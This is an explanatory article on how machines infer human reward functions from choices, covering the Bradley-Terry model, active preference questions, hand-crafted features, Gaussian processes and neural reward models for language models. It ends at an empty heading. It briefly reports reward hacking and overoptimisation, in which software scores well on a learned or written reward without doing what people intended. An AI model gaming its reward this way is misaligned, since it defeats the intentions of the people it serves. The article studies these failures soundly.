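# How machines infer what people want: hand-crafted features, neural reward models and questions written by language models

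## What does it mean to infer a reward function from preferences?

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much a particular person wants it. Economists call it a utility function. For a reader who likes science, a good science article gets a high number and a dull political one gets a low number, and software that has the function can use it to pick articles for that reader. Inferring a reward function means working out those numbers from evidence of what the person wants, usually their past choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what may be the largest published case. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the routes recommended using the results were 16 to 24% better by the researchers' measure.

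For some tasks, people can simply write the reward function down. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a program can learn superhuman play from that alone through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a reward. Scrambling an egg has no such scoring rule, and neither does driving well, which requires balancing speed against following distance and how often to change lanes. For tasks like these, specialists mostly guess a reward and adjust it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how researchers designed the rewards for eight papers on self-driving, and all eight cases followed some version of the same procedure. The researchers wrote a weighted sum of properties of the drive, watched what the software learned, and changed the weights or the properties until they were satisfied with the result. A handwritten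 reward can also have flaws that its designer notices late. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) points to driving and game-playing cases of "reward hacking", in which software scores well without doing what its designer intended.

People do have some insight into their own tastes. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies in which participants chose between options that differed in several respects and then reported how they thought they had chosen. The researchers compared each report with a computational model of the person's actual choices and found the self-reports more accurate than the judgements of informed observers. So a reader can probably say that science matters more to her than politics, but it is much harder for her to say that science is worth +2 and politics −1, or to give a figure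 for kinds of article she has never thought about.

Researchers are therefore interested in preference data, records of what people chose, rated or said they wanted. The most common form is a choice between two options. For *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), an expert watched 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar lander and gave a preference for each pair. If both craft had landed on the pad, the expert could prefer the faster landing. Such choices take little effort. Someone unsure whether an article deserves a 6 or a 7 can usually say which of two articles she would rather open.

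Market researchers often use ratings instead, and one of their studies shows why preferences over many options have to be inferred from a few answers. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) describes a survey for a credit-card company in which 12 attributes, including annual price, cash rebate and airport club admission, could be combined in 186,624 ways. The researchers picked 64 combinations, showed each respondent eight, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to take each card. They then used a model to draw conclusions about the other combinations.

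### From choices to numbers

For choices between two options the usual model is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards, through the logistic function:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead.

Suppose the news reader's reward for an article is a sum over its features. A feature is a named, measurable property of an option, such as whether an article is about science, and its weight is how much it adds to or subtracts from the reward. Her weight for science is +2 and her weight for politics is −1. Article A is about science, so its reward is 2; article B is about politics, so its reward is −1. The difference is 3, so she picks A over B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−3), which is about 0.95, or 20 times in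 21.

Economists explain the probability by assuming that she always takes what she likes best at that moment, but that the observer can't see everything that influences her, such as her mood or what she read at breakfast. If the hidden influences have an extreme value distribution, the logistic formula follows exactly. Machine learning researchers often reach the same formula by giving the chooser a bonus for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust doubt that this makes sense as a description of people, since it is unclear why anyone should care how random her own choices are.

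The model is an assumption, and it could be false for a given reader. Suppose we add an article C about gardening, which has neither feature and so has a reward of 0. The odds that she picks A over C are e², or about 7.4 to 1, and the odds that she picks C over B are e, or about 2.7 to 1. Under the model, the odds that she picks A over B must be the product of the two, about 20 to 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the model. They also note that the main alternative, which replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, usually gives very similar results. In both models only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 to the reward of every article changes no prediction. Whether the size of a reward can be recovered at all is therefore a separate question.

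In practice the weights are unknown, and the standard way to find them is maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability of the person's recorded choices under those weights, calculated by multiplying together the Bradley-Terry probability of each choice. The method then chooses the weights with the highest likelihood. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, as Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* points out.

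Suppose the reader sees 20 pairs, each with one science and one politics article, and picks science 19 times. The best-fitting gap between the two weights is the natural logarithm of 19, or 2.94, which predicts that she picks science 19 times in 20. A gap of 1 would make her choices about 27 times less probable. These data determine only the gap, so weights of +2 and −0.94 fit as well as +5 and +2.06, and distinguishing them would require pairs that include something like the gardening article. If she picks science all 20 times, no gap fits best, because a larger one always fits a little better. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite estimates when each option has its own reward: however one splits the options into two groups, each group must have beaten the other at least once.

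Short records are therefore awkward for maximum likelihood, which returns a single answer however thin the evidence. The alternative is to keep several candidate reward functions in play and give each a probability. One starts with a prior, the probabilities before any answers, multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood, and rescales so that the total is 1. The result is the posterior. Here are three candidate readers, equally probable at the outset, as the real one picks science over politics twice:

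| Weights (science, politics) | Before any choice | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −1 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| −1, +2 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

Maximum likelihood selects the first of these three and gives a probability of 0.95 that she will choose science next time. Averaging over the posterior gives 0.85, because after only two choices there is still a fair chance that she has no preference and chose science both times by luck.

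In practice, weights can take any value, so a program cannot list every candidate and has to approximate the posterior. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) keep a population of sampled weight vectors, which they call personas. After every answer, they reweight the personas and draw a new population from the result. The program can also use the posterior to choose questions with a higher expected information gain, which are those expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty more.

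### Origins

The mathematics is nearly a century old. Hamilton and colleagues trace the Bradley-Terry model to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959. The economist Daniel L. McFadden, who received the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for his work on discrete choice, built on Luce and others to model how individuals choose between a handful of alternatives. As he recounts in ACCESS Magazine, his team forecast that BART, the San Francisco area's new railway, would carry 6.3% of work trips, when the official forecast was about 15%; in 1975 it carried 6.2%. Marketing took a parallel course with conjoint analysis, the technique behind the credit-card survey, which grew out of a 1964 paper by Luce and John Tukey and reached the marketing journals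 in 1971. In machine learning the problem goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning, because it runs reinforcement learning backwards, from behaviour to reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Stuart Russell with introducing it in 1998. Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, along with a warning that has held up: a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. (A function that gives every outcome zero does so for any behaviour whatever.)

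### Three ways to do it

In the oldest method, a person chooses the features. An editor who wants to predict which articles a reader will open lists features such as science, politics and celebrity culture, and the computer learns only their weights. With so few numbers to find, a few dozen choices may be enough. But the computer can't learn the effect of anything missing from the list. If the reader mainly dislikes long articles and the editor didn't list length, the computer will attribute that dislike to whichever listed features tend to occur in long articles.

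A neural network can take in an article's text without a list of features and output a number. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the Bradley-Terry formula gives high probability to the recorded choices. The likelihood is the same as before, but the network now produces r(A) and r(B). Such a network, called a reward model, could capture a reader's taste for dry humour, which no editor would have put on a list. But it has far more parameters, and one reader seldom makes enough choices to set them, so developers commonly pool the choices of many people. *Reward Design with Language Models* reported in 2023 that methods for learning rewards from people either assumed large datasets or made restrictive assumptions about the reward, such as linearity.

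In the newest method, a language model, a program trained on text to produce text, writes questions for the reader. Asked which stories she finished last week, she might reply that she likes physics but skips disputes over research funding. The system would need many paired choices to establish the same thing. The result need not be an explicit formula. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, suggest treating the language model together with the transcript of the conversation as the reward function. They also found that the models of the time, without additional help, wrote relevant questions but seldom the most informative ones.

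### Four tests, and why accuracy does not settle them

We can compare the methods by holding back some of the reader's choices, fitting each method to the rest, and counting how many of the held-out choices it predicts correctly. In a similar test by Handa and colleagues, participants answer questions for five minutes and then choose between the articles in 15 pairs of real New York Times articles, and these choices serve as the test data. Failing such a test counts strongly against a method, but a method that passes may still have serious faults.

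An inferred reward function may overfit by capturing accidents of the data collected, so that its predictions fail on new options or new people. Testing it on held-out choices exposes an accident only if those choices don't share it. Suppose a reader likes science articles, and every science article in one week's paper was short. The method may wrongly infer that the reader likes short articles. Held-out pairs from the same week would seem to confirm this, but the reader's choice of a long science article next month would reveal the mistake.

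Adversarial susceptibility is how easily someone can find or build an adversarial input, an option that receives a high inferred reward although the person would not want it. For example, a publisher might stuff a celebrity story with scientific vocabulary. Pairs collected before publishers had any reason to do this will contain few such articles, so accuracy on those pairs is a poor measure of the risk. The same weakness can cause harm even when nobody intends it. Software that searches a million articles for the highest score, or writes articles to raise it, tends to arrive at articles whose inferred reward is too high. Accuracy averaged over ordinary articles can miss these errors because the search favours unusual ones. Overoptimisation means pushing an inferred reward so high that the outcome gets worse by the person's true reward.

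Interpretability is the degree to which a person can read and correct what a method has inferred. Two methods may both predict 80% of held-out choices, even though one infers a short list of weights that a person can dispute one by one and the other infers millions of parameters that she can't interpret.

Finally, quantitative estimation concerns whether a stated probability of 0.95 comes true about 95% of the time, and whether an inferred reward shows how much more the person wants one thing than another. If the news reader's weights were +4 and −2 instead of +2 and −1, the model would favour the same article in every possible pair, so its accuracy would not change. But its probability for the science article over the politics article would rise from 0.95 to 0.998, which implies she would choose politics about once in 400 times, when she actually does so once in 21. McFadden's railway forecast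 had a related flaw. It came within a tenth of a percentage point of the truth, but he says in ACCESS Magazine that it was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because his team had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. A planner who relied on the walking figure would have underestimated the need to reach stations by car or bus.

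## How are weights on hand-crafted features learned?

A designer who wants to infer how a passenger likes to be driven begins by listing features of a drive, such as its speed and its distance from other cars. The passenger compares trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one drive: where the car is at each moment, and how it steers and accelerates. Software adds up each feature over the trajectory, multiplies each total by a weight, and sums the results:

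R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … = w · Φ(ξ)

In this formula, ξ is a trajectory, Φ(ξ) is the list of its feature totals and w is the list of weights. The designer supplies Φ, so only w is unknown. With five features, the formula has to represent all of the passenger's driving preferences with five weights.

The Bradley-Terry model links the passenger's choices to w through the difference in reward between trajectories A and B, which is now w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)).

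A designer could instead record how the passenger drives and infer the weights from that. But few people can steer every joint of a robot arm through a task, and even people who can demonstrate a task may not want a machine to do it their way. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive as they do, but actually wanted a more defensive one.

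### A loop of questions

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) developed the system that many later researchers built on. The program repeatedly shows a person two trajectories, records which one she prefers, updates the posterior over the weights, and constructs the next pair. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral thesis that covers the same work, lists five features for driving: how close the car comes to the edge of the road, whether it keeps to its lane, how far its speed is from the limit, how well its heading matches the road's, and how close it comes to another car. Both trajectories start from the same scene, and the other car moves identically in both, so the person compares only what her own car does.

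The program starts by assigning equal probability to every list of weights whose length (the square root of the sum of squares) is at most 1. Each answer then updates these probabilities, as it did for the three candidate newspaper readers. The program works with a sample of these lists, drawn by a random walk that spends more time among the more probable ones. To make the next pair, it adjusts the scene and the car's controls to maximize a measure of how much the answer will narrow down the weights. It can therefore present situations that a passenger would seldom meet on the road, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

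Sadigh first tested the loop on a simulated passenger whose weights were known and who always chose the trajectory with the higher reward. Sadigh measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the inferred and true weights, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. One alternative method drew two plausible lists of weights and showed the best drive under each. Another searched a fixed sample of pairs for the most useful one. The full method, which constructs pairs from scratch, came closer to the true weights than either, and after 200 questions the posterior was concentrated near them. Constructing pairs no longer helped when Sadigh allowed questions about any combination of feature differences, whether or not a car could produce it, so the hard part is evidently finding two feasible drives that differ in an informative way.

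The program started from the same reference distribution for every human participant and asked each one ten questions. Participants then rated drives that followed the inferred weights higher than drives that followed slightly or heavily altered versions. But most participants ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh attributes this to the limits of the features and the simulator. The shared starting distribution may also have contributed, because ten answers can shift the posterior only by a limited amount.

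### What is a question worth?

Suppose a passenger cares about at most two things, speed and room (distance from other cars), and three pairs of weights are equally probable. Her weights are (2, 0) if she cares only about speed, (0, 2) if she cares only about room, and (1, 1) if she values them equally. We can show her a fast, crowded drive with features (1, 0) and a slow, roomy one with features (0, 1). The fast drive's reward minus the slow drive's is 2, −2 and 0 in the three cases, so she chooses the fast drive with probability 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50 respectively.

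The average of these is 0.50, so before asking we have no idea what she will answer. The standard measure of such uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Our uncertainty about the answer is therefore 1 bit. But some of it comes from the passenger's own inconsistency, and would remain even if we knew her weights. A passenger who chooses the fast drive with probability 0.88 or 0.12 has an entropy of 0.53 bits, and one who tosses a mental coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The average over the three candidates is 0.68. The expected information gain is what remains when we subtract this noise:

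expected information gain = H(average p) − average of H(p) = 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits

We can check the result against the posterior. Three equally probable candidates have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If she picks the fast drive, their probabilities become 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33, which have an entropy of 1.270 bits, so we gain about 0.32 bits. If she picks the slow drive, the probabilities for the speed lover and the room lover swap, and the gain is the same.

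If she instead chooses between a drive that is both fast and roomy, (1, 1), and one that is neither, (0, 0), the difference in reward is 2 for all three candidates, so each predicts the better drive with probability 0.88. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy are both 0.53, so the gain is zero. We would learn nothing about her weights from her answer, although it would probably be sensible.

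A starker contrast between the drives increases the gain. If their features are (3, 0) and (0, 3), the speed lover and the room lover almost always choose the drive that suits their taste, and the gain rises to 0.65 bits. It can never exceed 1 bit, because a choice between two options has only two outcomes. Ten answers can therefore identify one candidate among at most 1,024 equally probable ones, and usually among far fewer.

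Working out the best sequence of questions in advance is computationally intractable in general, so programs pick the best next question and repeat. This shortcut costs less than one might fear. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that a program choosing one question at a time from a finite set gathers at least 95% of the information of the best sequence if it may ask about three times as many questions. (The general rule is a fraction 1 − ε for a factor of log 1/ε.)

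### Why volume removal gave way to information gain

Sadigh and colleagues scored their questions by volume removal rather than information gain. Volume removal measures how much probability an answer removes before the program rescales the total to 1. Suppose the passenger chooses the fast drive over the slow one. The three candidates each had a probability of one third, so multiplying by 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50 leaves a total of 0.5, which means the answer has removed half the volume. For each pair of drives, the program works out which answer would remove less, then picks the pair for which that smaller amount is largest.

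Unfortunately, probability can disappear without anybody learning anything. If the two drives are identical, every candidate predicts each answer with probability 0.5. Either answer halves all three probabilities, the total falls to 0.5, and rescaling puts every candidate back where it started. Here are the two scores for four questions put to the same passenger:

| Question | Expected information gain (bits) | Volume removed, at least |
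|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| (3, 0) or (0, 3) | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, 0) or (1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |

No question between two options can guarantee the removal of more than half the volume, so the useless question in the last row is as good as any by this measure. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a set of identical options always maximises volume removal. They argue that the method had worked in practice because the best pair is hard to find, and the search tends to stop at a good pair before it reaches the useless optimum. The result also weakens a guarantee in Sadigh's thesis that choosing one question at a time removes nearly as much volume as the best strategy could, because a program that showed only identical pairs would meet that guarantee.

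A more common problem is that the two options are almost identical. Suppose a household robot's preferred speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half means asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfectly consistent person could answer, but a real person cannot tell the two speeds apart. Such a question has low information gain, because the measure subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer from the program's. The best questions are those that the person could answer easily, whatever her weights, but whose answers the program cannot predict.

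Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores in four simulated settings: an abstract control problem, a driving task, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot (a wheeled base with one arm) that reaches past obstacles. They drew 100 lists of true weights at random, simulated noisy answers, and had each method choose its questions from 500,000 pairs. With information gain, the estimates approached the true weights faster in every setting. It also led to fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

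In the human test, 15 people took part in the simulations and 12 worked with the real Fetch. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in every setting. They said more often that they couldn't distinguish the options with volume removal, and the difference was statistically significant in the driving and tossing tasks. At the end of those two tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimised for each set of inferred weights, and on average they preferred the one from information gain. The researchers had asked participants to rank the features beforehand to encourage consistency, so people who had never thought about the features might give noisier answers.

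Two additions made the questions less tiresome. The first lets a person answer "about equal" when she sees little difference between the options. A threshold δ represents the smallest difference she can perceive. At δ = 1, the value used in the simulations, she gives that answer 46% of the time when the two options have equal reward. The second addition assigns each question a penalty, measured in bits like information, and stops the questioning once every remaining question has a penalty larger than the information it is expected to yield. If the penalty is 0.4 bits, it is worth asking our passenger about (3, 0) and (0, 3) but not about (1, 0) and (0, 1). Bıyık and colleagues prove that this stopping rule is optimal, essentially because later answers partly repeat what earlier ones revealed, so if no single question is worth asking now, a longer series isn't either.

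All of this relies on the model of how people choose. If the passenger is far less consistent than the formula assumes, the program will overestimate the value of questions it considers easy. An informative question can also give the person answering it a false impression of the program's progress. Suppose a robot has learned where to stack the dishes and is unsure only about how high to carry them. It may show a user two clips that differ in carrying height but both end with the dishes in the wrong place, and she may reasonably conclude that it hasn't learned where they go.

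### Choosing questions in batches

The search for a good pair is slow. In the simulations in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), choosing one question at a time by volume removal took 79 seconds per question for driving and 189 seconds for a simulated swimmer. Choosing ten at a time reduced the average to between 4 and 6 seconds per question.

The ten questions that score highest individually tend to be similar, so the tenth answer adds little to the first nine. The method that worked best on average starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs, finds the two most similar pairs, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten are left. In the abstract control problem, choosing questions in batches required more answers than choosing them one at a time, but fewer than choosing them at random. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that their timings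 may favour batches, because they sampled the pool of candidate pairs in advance.

Ten people then answered 150 questions each. About 70 answers were enough to learn safe and sensible driving, and about 100 to learn to toss a ball. As in the earlier study, the participants' driving weights were very similar, with two exceptions. One person preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other mistook some collisions for near misses and thought them acceptable for the sake of speed. In the tossing task, where people could favour either basket, the participants fell into four groups. So a handful of features can reveal differences in taste, at least in tasks where people have reason to disagree.

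### Answers that carry more than a choice

Bayes' rule doesn't require answers to be choices. It needs only the probability of the answer under each candidate list of weights, and researchers can write down such a probability for many other kinds of reply. Basu and colleagues ask a second question after each comparison: which feature was most responsible for your preference? They assume that a person is more likely to name a feature the more it matters to her and the more the two trajectories differ in it. For feature f the probability is

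P(f) = e^(β w_f |ΔΦ_f|) / Σᵢ e^(β wᵢ |ΔΦᵢ|)

where ΔΦ_f is the difference in that feature, the sum runs over all the features, and a higher β means a more reliable answer. The formula makes most sense if the designer has defined each feature so that more of it is better.

The passenger's choice between a fast, roomy drive and a slow, crowded one gave us no information about her weights. We can learn more by asking which feature decided it. With β set to 1, the speed lover says "speed" with probability 0.88, the room lover with probability 0.12 and the passenger who values both with probability 0.50. These are the same probabilities as for the first question, so the follow-up also yields 0.32 bits.

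Basu and colleagues used seven driving features, including a preference for the right-hand lane and an aversion to reversing. In simulations with 20 different lists of true weights and up to 40 questions, adding the feature question brought the inferred weights closer to the true ones, whether the simulated answers were perfect or noisy. In a pilot with a few real people, participants were also unexpectedly more consistent in their comparisons when a feature question followed. The estimated coefficient for consistency, which multiplies the difference in reward in the choice formula, was 5.65 with the feature question and 1.6 without it. At a reward difference of 1, this means choosing the better trajectory 99.6% of the time instead of 83%. The extra question may have made people think harder, but the program had also selected pairs that differed in only a few features, and those are easier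 to compare.

In the user study in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, ten students with at least a year's driving experience each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the feature question. They then chose between the resulting drives in ten new scenes, and picked the drive learned with the feature question 74% of the time. Both methods used the same number of comparisons, but participants gave two answers instead of one when they named a feature, so the study doesn't show which method makes better use of a person's time.

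Letting people answer "I don't know" to the feature question also helped in simulation, raising the probability of one set of true weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. But when the researchers made the program account for this option when selecting questions, the probability fell to 0.003. They had expected a more accurate model of the person to improve the results, and suspect that such a model interacts badly with volume removal.

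People also reveal their weights in ordinary speech. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who asks for the JetBlue flight. If software books it and then infers a reward from the booking alone, it learns only that this flight beat the others, perhaps because it was the cheapest. Her wording is further evidence, because if she cared about price she could have asked for the cheapest flight. Suppose she is equally likely to care only about price or only about the airline, and the JetBlue flight is the best choice either way. If she would refer to the flight by its airline 30% of the time when she cares about price and 90% of the time when she cares about the airline, her wording alone raises the probability that she cares about the airline from 0.50 to 0.75.

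Lin and colleagues built a model that treats an utterance both as a request for an action and as evidence about the reward behind it. They tested it on a flight-booking task in which people wrote in natural language. The model inferred rewards more accurately, and picked better flights from new sets of options, than an approach that first turned the language into a choice and then inferred the reward from that choice alone.

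Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to questions about features in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. Pragmatics is the study of how listeners get more from a remark than its literal meaning. If a forager picks one mushroom over another and remarks on its colour, a listener will suspect that colour matters to her and that size, which she didn't mention, matters less. Peng and colleagues ask people which example they prefer and which of its features they prefer. Their method can learn from the answers whether or not people state which features are relevant. In tests with images and text, it reached accurate rewards after fewer comparisons than learning from choices between examples alone. The researchers then tried it with people in a mushroom-foraging task.

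Feature questions work only if people understand the features. Speed is easy to understand, but a designer may also include the exponential of the negative squared distance to the kerb, and few passengers could say whether that influenced them.

### When a feature is missing

Suppose a passenger likes speed and hates hard braking, so that her true reward is 1 × speed − 2 × braking, but the designer has left braking off the list. Suppose also that in the pairs of drives she compares, a drive that is faster by one unit always has 0.8 units more braking. Each extra unit of speed then changes her reward by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The program will infer a weight of −0.6 for speed and predict her choices among such pairs very well. But on an empty motorway, where nobody needs to brake, the negative weight will make the car drive very slowly.

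Asking more questions of the same kind tightens the posterior around −0.6, so the program becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Pairs that vary speed without braking would expose the mistake, but if the program scores questions only by the features on its list, nothing in the scoring favors those pairs. If braking varies independently of everything on the list, her choices look erratic and the inferred weights shrink towards zero. Software that searches for the trajectory with the highest inferred reward can also sacrifice anything the designer didn't list.

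Sadigh acknowledges in the thesis that a person's true reward may not be a weighted sum of the chosen features, in which case no amount of learning will find it. Sadigh also examines how large an error would be dangerous. In one simulation, a self-driving car crosses an intersection and relies on an inferred reward to predict a human driver. They don't collide if the driver behaves as predicted. Sadigh then searched for the most harmful thing the driver could do while following a slightly different reward, and found that a discrepancy of 0.025 was enough for the car to violate its safety requirement. In another scenario, the figure was 0.11. To estimate the actual discrepancy, Sadigh proposes showing people more pairs and checking how often their choices contradict the predicted difference in reward, and by how much.

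Sometimes a feature measures the right thing in the wrong form. No single weight on speed can describe a passenger who likes 50 km/h and dislikes both 30 and 70, because going faster is sometimes better and sometimes worse. Sadigh's speed feature avoids this by measuring the squared distance from the speed limit, but that works only because the designer guessed the ideal speed. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replace the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which options with similar features probably have similar rewards. A formula called the kernel uses the options' features to set how strongly their rewards are correlated. With one common kernel and a length scale of 10 km/h, the rewards of driving at 50 and 55 have a correlation of 0.88, while those of driving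 at 50 and 80 have a correlation of 0.01.

With a Gaussian process, a passenger's answer about 50 km/h shifts the estimate for 55 but barely changes the estimate for 80, and the inferred reward can rise to a peak and fall again without anyone specifying the peak. The program can still choose its questions actively, because a Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty at every point. However, it needs answers from across the range of features, whereas a linear model can extrapolate from a few. It also still relies on the designer's features. It can learn that the passenger likes moderate speed, or that she likes speed only when there is plenty of room, but it can't learn that she hates braking if nobody measured braking.

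For that, the program needs access to the trajectory itself. One approach keeps the hand-crafted features and adds one or more that a small neural network computes from the raw record of the drive:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) + v · g(ξ)

Here g is the output of the network and v is its weight. Training fits w, v and the network together to the recorded choices. Since the record contains the car's speed at every moment, the network could in principle learn to compute how hard the car brakes, and the weight for speed could return to +1, but this is not guaranteed. If faster drives in the data always involve more braking, many combinations of w and g fit the choices equally well, and the network may partly duplicate a feature already listed. The weight for speed then no longer measures how much the passenger cares about speed. As with any reward model, one person also gives few answers relative to the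 number of parameters.

A designer can help fill gaps in the feature list by asking people about the missing feature directly or by having a language model propose candidates. In experiments with a seven-jointed robot arm, roboticists had people teach the robot individual features first, then inferred how much each one mattered. This took less human input than training a deep network on the whole reward at once, and the result generalised better to new situations. However, the method requires someone to notice that a feature is missing and to know which one.

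## How does a neural network learn a reward without named features?

A backflip is hard to describe as a weighted sum of features, but almost anyone can see which of two attempts is closer to one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on such judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The network took in a simulated robot's raw observations and actions, rather than a list of features, and output a reward for each moment.

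The robot started with random movements, and from then on three processes ran at the same time. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that both were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers fitted the reward network to all the answers so far. They also used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the policy, to choose movements that maximised the predicted reward, and the next clips came from the robot's latest attempts.

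The researchers connected rewards with answers by adding up the predicted rewards over each clip and putting the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. The adjusted formula therefore never gives a choice a probability above 0.95, however large the difference in reward.

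On eight simulated robotics tasks, software trained on 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well as software trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In Enduro, a racing game, the software did better than a standard program trained on the game's own score, because people gave credit for getting closer to overtaking another car. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were hard to follow. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so these experiments needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

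The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected all of them at the start of training, the reward network captured only part of what counts in a game. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played volleys that never ended.

### From clips to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to writing and reported that a language model could learn a style, such as vivid physical description, from very little preference data. Most developers still follow the design set out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT.

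A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last layers turn what it has read into a long list of numbers, and a final step converts that list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, the developer removes the final step and puts in a single set of weights that turns the list into one number:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and h(x, y) is the list of numbers that the network computes from both. The formula is a weighted sum, like w · Φ(ξ) for driving. A designer wrote Φ by hand, but training adjusts both w and the parameters that produce h. The list usually has thousands of entries, and nobody chooses or names them.

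Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For one comparison, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))]

where y₁ is the response the person chose and y₂ the one she rejected. The parameters with the lowest total loss are also the ones with the highest likelihood, so this is maximum likelihood again.

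Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of an article about a new telescope. Summary A explains what astronomers saw, summary B dwells on the budget, and a person prefers A. If the model gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of −0.5, the difference is 2, the predicted probability that she prefers A is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the rewards are swapped, the difference is −2, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

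Training then changes the parameters to widen the difference in favour of A. The strength of the push is 1 minus the probability, so it is 0.12 for the pair in the right order and 0.88 for the pair in the wrong order. Wrongly ranked pairs therefore have the most effect on training, and pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin have almost none.

The loss depends only on differences in reward, so the developer has to set the zero point separately. For InstructGPT, the researchers shifted the rewards so that responses written by their labellers averaged 0.

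### What pretraining contributes

Only the final weights w start from random values. The rest of the network comes from a language model that has already processed a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Because pretraining covers things like what a telescope is and how to tell when a summary contradicts an article, the network only has to learn from the comparisons which of the differences it can detect matter to people.

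*Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides good evidence that a neural network can learn a reward without named features. The researchers trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with people's choices 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (66.9%). When the researchers altered summaries by swapping who did what to whom, the same model gave the original the higher reward in 97.2% of cases. In a further test, doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, while doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1.

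A reward model also inherits unintended biases from the pretrained model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They recorded the rewards for one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about personal achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models ranked words about love and relationships higher.

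To test whether the preference data caused this, the researchers trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training and never closed. When they varied the amount of data, they needed roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap substantially, and models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after that many. Two developers who collect the same answers from the same people can therefore end up with different reward functions if they start from different base models.

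### Why thousands or millions of comparisons

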